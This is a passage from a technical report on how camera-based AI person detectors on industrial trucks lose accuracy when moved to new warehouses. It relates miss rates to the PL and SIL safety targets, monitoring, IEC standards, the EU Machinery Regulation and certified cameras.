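| New lamps or an uncovered window | Brightness, glare and image noise | Encounters on the affected shifts |
| New uniforms or protective suits | What people look like | Encounters with people wearing them |
| A software update or a new threshold | Confidence scores, misses and delay | The stored footage, then new encounters |
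| Faster trucks | The distance at which detection must begin | Encounters at the longer distance |

A software update is the easiest change to overlook, because nothing at the site looks different. Feifel and colleagues found that even a retrained version of the same design can need a different threshold. Running the new version on stored footage quickly shows whether it misses people the old one found. The footage gradually becomes less useful as a test if the supplier adjusts the detector to the results, so the buyer should keep some of it from the supplier.

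### Monitoring without labels

Between tests, the system can record the number of detections per hour, the distribution of confidence scores, image brightness and processing speed without anyone labelling images. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to look at the footage, though it might be harmless. For example, fewer detections could mean a quiet week.

Another approach is to look for contradictions in the detector's output. If a person's track ends in the middle of an aisle, the detector probably lost them. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compared two such cues on video from a computer game: gaps in tracks over time and disagreement between the two images of a stereo camera. For one detector, the cues flagged 13,205 and 8,572 likely errors. Most of the errors flagged by each cue were not flagged by the other, so a site using both would find more errors than with either alone. But neither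 cue can flag a worker whom the detector never finds, in any frame or from either camera.

These checks also tend to miss errors that last. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) inserted position errors into simulated traffic data. Plausibility checks caught more than 95% of brief errors larger than 0.4 m in one test, but became less effective as errors lasted for more frames.

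Some monitors also suppress detections that look unlike their training data, which can be dangerous. SMIRK's monitor compares each image with the system's training data. In the final test, within 80 m, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Once the monitor rejected an object, it kept rejecting it. The simulated people in that test were all new to the system and included a child and a construction worker, so their unfamiliar appearance may explain many of the rejections. In a warehouse, such a monitor could reject a worker in a new uniform. Having it notify a technician is safer than letting it cancel alarms.

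*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by how much safety they add and how rarely they intervene unnecessarily. Measuring either requires knowing when the detector was wrong, so someone has to label a sample before the site can trust the monitor.

Labels are also necessary for keeping the miss rate up to date. Herd and colleagues propose running a detector in shadow mode, where it processes live images but controls nothing, and updating a separate estimate for each situation as evidence arrives. With their default starting assumption, the estimated share of people found is

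(people found + 1) ÷ (people checked + 2)

For the 22 people in fog, this gives 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The reported uncertainty stays high for situations with little data, so the site can see where to collect more. But updating an estimate requires knowing whether the detector found or missed each person, and shadow mode alone doesn't provide that. If the system also counts easy daytime encounters as a harder situation, the estimate for the harder situation becomes too optimistic.

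A practical routine is to choose a few hours of footage at random each month, have someone mark every encounter without seeing the detector's boxes, and add the results to the record for each group. At 25 encounters a month, it takes a year to collect 300, so a slow decline may go unnoticed for months. Changes such as new uniforms therefore need a separate test when they happen.

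## What the drops mean for a detector used as a safety function

How dangerous a drop in accuracy is depends on what else would stop the machine. A person detector can warn a driver, work beside a safety-rated laser scanner, or be the only thing that stops a truck from hitting someone. A miss rate that is acceptable in a driver alarm can be thousands of times too high for a detector working alone.

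### Three uses of the same detector

A driver alarm only has to catch the people the driver overlooks. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a camera for this purpose, and Motec's *Person detection camera with integrated AI functionality* announces one for industrial trucks. Motec planned to show its camera at a trade fair in March 2026.

Safety engineers accept more failures from a device that only assists. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a camera system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. That limit is 1,000 times the highest one for a robot that works next to people.

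A drop in accuracy still matters. Suppose a driver overlooks 1 person in 200 and the alarm misses 1 in 10. If the two kinds of miss are independent, both miss 1 person in 2,000. If a move to a new site doubles the alarm's misses, both miss 1 in 1,000, which is still a fifth of the driver's rate alone. But drivers who have learned to rely on the alarm may look less carefully. If they overlook 1 person in 40, both miss 1 in 200, and the site is no safer than it was without the alarm. The site should therefore measure the alarm's miss rate and tell the drivers.

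A drop in the camera detector's accuracy is less dangerous on a truck that also has a safety-rated scanner, because the scanner doesn't have to recognise people. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, explain that systems with a protective zone stop the robot when anything enters the zone and treat every object there as a person. An unfamiliar uniform or posture affects them much less. If the camera detector gets worse at a new site, the truck loses some early warnings but keeps the scanner's rated protection.

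This only holds if adding the camera doesn't reduce the protection the scanner provides. Suppose a truck travels at 3 m/s and its scanner covers 4.7 m, which is enough for the truck to stop with a 2 m margin. The site then raises the speed to 5 m/s because the camera can detect people farther away. With the same assumptions about braking and processing time, the truck now needs more than 6 m to stop, even without a margin. The scanner still covers only 4.7 m, so it would detect someone standing in the truck's path too late. Only the camera could detect them in time, which makes it the safety function even if nobody decided that it should be.

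When the detector is the only thing that stops the machine, the machine doesn't stop for the additional people the detector misses at the new site.

### Hourly targets and what they leave out

Engineers rate a machine's safety functions on one of two scales. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which go from 1 to 3 for machinery. A risk assessment determines the required level. According to Thumm and colleagues, robots that work with people commonly need PL d, which allows an average of between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failures per million hours. SIL 2 covers the same range. For a truck that runs 2,000 hours a year, the upper limit is an average of one dangerous failure every 500 years.

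The testing company Intertek (2026) explains that engineers use hourly failure figures for functions that act often, and a probability of failure per demand for functions that rarely act, such as some in the oil and gas industry. A truck that operates around people all day needs the hourly figure.

According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a system's performance level depends on its redundancy, the average time a channel runs before it fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures the system detects itself, its resistance to faults that hit several channels at once, and its hourly failure probability.

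The hourly calculation therefore covers only parts that fail. If a camera's output freezes and the truck no longer stops, that counts as a dangerous failure. If every part works but the network gives a kneeling worker too low a score for the truck to stop, the worker is in the same danger, but the calculation doesn't include that case.

Standards for protective sensors do address this difference. IEC 61496 sorts equipment such as light curtains and laser scanners into types. *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015), from the German statutory accident insurer DGUV, matches Type 2 to PL c or SIL 1, Type 3 to PL d or SIL 2, and Type 4 to PL e or SIL 3. DGUV notes that a type also takes account of environmental influences, optical performance and the detection principle, which limit how much a sensor can reduce risk however reliable its electronics are.

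DGUV also found that some manufacturers had applied SIL only to hardware reliability, so a product could be both Type 2 and SIL 3. A Type 2 device can also have a lower probability of dangerous failure per hour than its type requires. A low figure on a data sheet therefore doesn't show that the sensor detects people well. Pilz's *EN/IEC 61496* gives the practical rule that a Type 2 light curtain is only for applications up to PL c.

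The camera parts of IEC 61496 don't cover a person detector on a truck. The IEC (2022) specifications for cameras that use a reference pattern and for stereo cameras both exclude complex classification of objects. The stereo specification also excludes moving installations, and it refers readers to IEC TS 62998-1 for what it doesn't cover.

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers how dependably a sensor detects people and how its surroundings affect that. Its planned replacement, IEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), went out for a vote between February and May 2026. The draft states that ISO 13849 and similar standards give too little guidance to prevent sensors from failing to detect a specified object under some environmental conditions, which can create an intolerable risk. It sets separate limits on how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection.

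The draft defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. This definition matters more than the hourly figure to a buyer with a new warehouse, because a sensor can still carry its rating when it is used outside those limits.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes a method for fire and gas systems in the process industry that treats the sensors' coverage of the hazard as a separate number from the probability that the system fails. A person detector would also need two numbers, one for how often its hardware fails and one for how often it misses people at the site.

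### One missed person in 100 hours

Suppose a truck meets 10 people an hour and tests at the site support a claim that its detector misses fewer than 0.1% of encounters. The expected number of misses could then be as high as

10 encounters per hour × 0.001 = 0.01 per hour

This is one missed person every 100 hours, or 20 a year for a truck that runs 2,000 hours a year. The upper limit of PL d is 10,000 times lower. To stay below it, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million. Demonstrating that would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss, because the number needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate.

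| Claim | Highest miss rate per encounter | Encounters without a miss | Time for one truck running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 days |
| SIL 1, upper limit (10⁻⁵ an hour) | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 or PL d, upper limit (10⁻⁶ an hour) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 340 years |
| SIL 2 or PL d, lower limit (10⁻⁷ an hour) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3,400 years |

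The comparison assumes that the truck has to stop at every encounter, that nothing else would stop it, and that every miss is a dangerous failure. The detector's true miss rate could also be well below 0.1%, because the test gives only an upper bound.

A miss doesn't always cause harm, because the person may step aside or the truck may turn off before reaching them. If 1 miss in 100 caused an injury, the truck in the example would injure someone every 10,000 hours, or every five years. Injuries would stay below one per million hours only if fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 caused one. But the risk assessment that sets the required level usually already considers how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. An engineer who also lowers the miss rate in the calculation for these reasons counts them twice.

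A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier to link the detector's performance to the safety target, as researchers on industrial systems already do. The supplier could object that the hourly limit was meant for hardware failures, not missed people. That objection fits how engineers treat ordinary software. Pai notes that aviation guidelines set no failure probability for software and instead require more careful development where the consequences are worse. But he expects regulators to require a link between safety targets and the performance of learned components.

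### Can a certificate move to another site?

Some of the evidence suggests that a certificate based on one dataset can't carry over to a new site. None of the authors discussed here puts it quite so generally, but it follows from Pai's definition of failure. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic. They seem random only because images arrive in an unpredictable order. The probability of failure is therefore

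P(failure) = sum over all images x of (1 if the detector is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (how often x occurs)

Moving the detector changes only how often each image occurs, but that is enough to change the probability that it misses a person. Suppose a detector misses 5% of crouching workers and 0.1% of everyone else. At a site where 1% of encounters involve crouching, it misses about 0.15% of people. At a site with low shelves, where 10% of encounters do, it misses 0.59%, nearly four times the rate, even though the software and its miss rate for each group are the same.

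Thumm and colleagues bound the rate of dangerous failures of a stereo-camera system for a robot arm at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside PL d. They too state that their result holds under their test distribution, where a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace, and that it is necessary but not sufficient for PL d. If a person spent 23 minutes there and failures rose in proportion, the rate would be ten times higher and outside PL d. Their method also assumes that one person is present throughout. They defer the case of people entering or leaving to future work, but people entering the zone are the main concern in a warehouse.

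The cross-dataset results partly support this argument. Cascade R-CNN trained on EuroCity Persons had slightly less error on CityPersons than its control, so moving a detector doesn't always reduce its accuracy. But the old score isn't enough to tell which moves will, as the test of lift-fork detectors in an Amazon warehouse showed. Even a mild loss would put a detector over the limit of PL d if it only just met that limit at its old site. A 40% increase in missed encounters would be enough, and the error of the best general detectors rose by about that much on Caltech's streets.

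Others argue that either a second safeguard or a narrow, written operating domain with tests at each site solves the problem. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, take this approach in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026). Their system has three ceiling cameras around a robot arm that must stop for people but not for automated vehicles. They write down the conditions in which the system must work, collect difficult cases, measure the misses and revise the design. The institute is helping to write the coming international specification on AI in safety functions, so it has an interest in this approach.

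A narrow domain removes some causes of a drop in accuracy. A site can fix the camera height and lighting and prescribe clothing, but it has less control over what people do. Kurzidem and colleagues' domain limits walking speed to 1.6 m/s, so someone running would be outside it. Their examples of missed people were a worker bending down to tie a shoe and another hidden by the box they were carrying. Both are ordinary behaviour in the workplace they describe, so narrowing the domain hadn't removed the misses.

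On 2,520 test frames chosen to include difficult cases, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, a miss rate of 0.2518. Kurzidem and colleagues set out to meet PL b, which they define as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculate that nine frames in a row would be enough:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004, which is below 0.00001

The left side of this comparison is the probability of missing one person nine times in a row, but the right side is a rate per hour. With 10 encounters an hour and one run of nine frames in each, the rate would be about 0.00004 an hour, four times the limit. Runs of eleven frames would be enough to meet the limit.

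But the calculation only works if the frames are independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues point out. If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves somebody the detector never finds, more frames can't bring the rate below one missed person in 100 hours.

Site tests are also limited by how many encounters they can include. A few hundred can show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people, which is useful for a driver alarm or an extra layer of protection, but no single warehouse can collect 30 million encounters. A supplier could reach that number by pooling encounters from 1,000 trucks over about four months of continuous running, but this would only establish the average over those sites. If 1% of sites had a miss rate 100 times higher than the rest, the average would only roughly double. Using the pooled figure for a new warehouse assumes that it resembles the others, which the cross-dataset drops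 give reason to doubt. BSI, the British standards body, also notes in its summary of IEC TS 62998-1 that the specification doesn't consider "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a record of past operation.

A second safeguard does more, provided it fails for different reasons. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and an independent safeguard misses 1 in 10,000, both miss the same person 1 time in 10 million, which puts the truck in the example at the limit of PL d. Kurzidem and colleagues add motion detection that uses no AI, so it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. However, it uses the same cameras, so a dirty lens or strong glare could affect both methods. Motion detection could also miss somebody lying still. If motion alone stopped the arm, the arm would also stop for passing vehicles, which it is supposed to ignore.

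*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a broader combination for an orchard robot, in which camera and lidar detectors send their results to a safety controller rated PL e and SIL 3. The controller can stop the robot when the detectors disagree. For example, it could trigger a stop if one detector finds a person within 4 m and another finds no high-visibility vest. The same work advises against one candidate method, a camera classifier for hazards, because it did poorly in field tests. The PL e rating applies only to the controller, so it can't compensate when every sensor misses a person.

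The strongest version of this approach uses a safety-rated scanner as the second safeguard. The scanner provides the rated stop and the detector is an extra layer, so a drop in the detector's accuracy at a new site reduces safety much less. This is sound engineering, but it isn't evidence that the detector could be the only safeguard.

### Standards and law when the site changes

No published machinery standard specifies how much accuracy a learned person detector may lose when it is moved to a new site. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function, as when a detector works alone, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as when a safety-rated scanner works beside the detector. TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko, a testing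 and certification company.

Its successor, TS 22440, is still unfinished. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody could use it yet, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026. For now, developers have to borrow from other standards. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a student thesis with the Swedish research institute RISE, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) combined ISO 13849-1 with a standard for AI in road vehicles. Their system, which recognises authorised people at a gate, reached 97% accuracy at best, and they warn that they tested it in only one controlled environment.

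IEC's draft for protective sensors gives the most usable guidance. It places duties on whoever integrates and installs a sensor as well as on its maker. Under the draft, a sensor's claimed detection capability holds only within the maker's limits of use, so a buyer can ask for those limits in writing and compare them with the new site's light, distances, clothing and postures. The IEC committee says the draft may still change and isn't yet suitable as a reference.

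Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* and DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* both give this date, and TÜV NORD's adds that there is no period in which both laws apply. The European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

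It is debatable whether the special category for "self-evolving" systems includes a detector whose weights never change after training. Nemko reads the rule broadly and says any AI system with a safety function needs a third-party assessment. Taken literally, "self-evolving" better describes a detector that keeps learning at each site. That reading would exclude a frozen detector, although its accuracy can also fall sharply when it is moved to a new site.

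The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) adds that the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Retraining a detector on local images or lowering its threshold is a modification, though not necessarily a substantial one. Moving a truck to another warehouse can raise the miss rate as much as a modification can, even though nothing on the truck changes. The buyer should therefore test again after any of these changes, whether or not the law requires it. BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, says that harmonised standards and national provisions will spell out the requirements for AI.

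### Certified cameras

Companies already sell cameras with safety certificates, but the certificates cover different jobs.

| Product | Certificate | What the camera does |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta's AI sensor | SIL 1 | Detects a person in a critical zone and stops the machine |
| SICK's safeVisionary2 | PL c | Monitors a three-dimensional protective field |
| LUIS's EDGE AI camera | GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71 | Distinguishes people from obstacles and warns the driver |

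Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the maker's own announcement, describes the closest example to a detector that stops a machine by itself. The company calls its product the first certified camera sensor of its kind. SIL 1 allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures an hour as SIL 2. If the hourly limit applied to missed people, demonstrating even SIL 1 would take about 3 million encounters at 10 an hour. A buyer should therefore ask the certifier whether it tested only the electronics and the development process, or also how many people the sensor found, and in what places.

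Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports on the SICK camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light. The camera monitors a space, which makes it more like a scanner than a person detector, so unfamiliar clothing or postures should affect it less. Clothing that reflects very little light could still affect it.

LUIS reports that BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry, certified its camera on 27 March 2025 under test principles for construction. Anyone buying it for a warehouse should first check whether the certificate covers that setting. A certificate for a driver warning is no evidence that the camera can safely stop a driverless truck.
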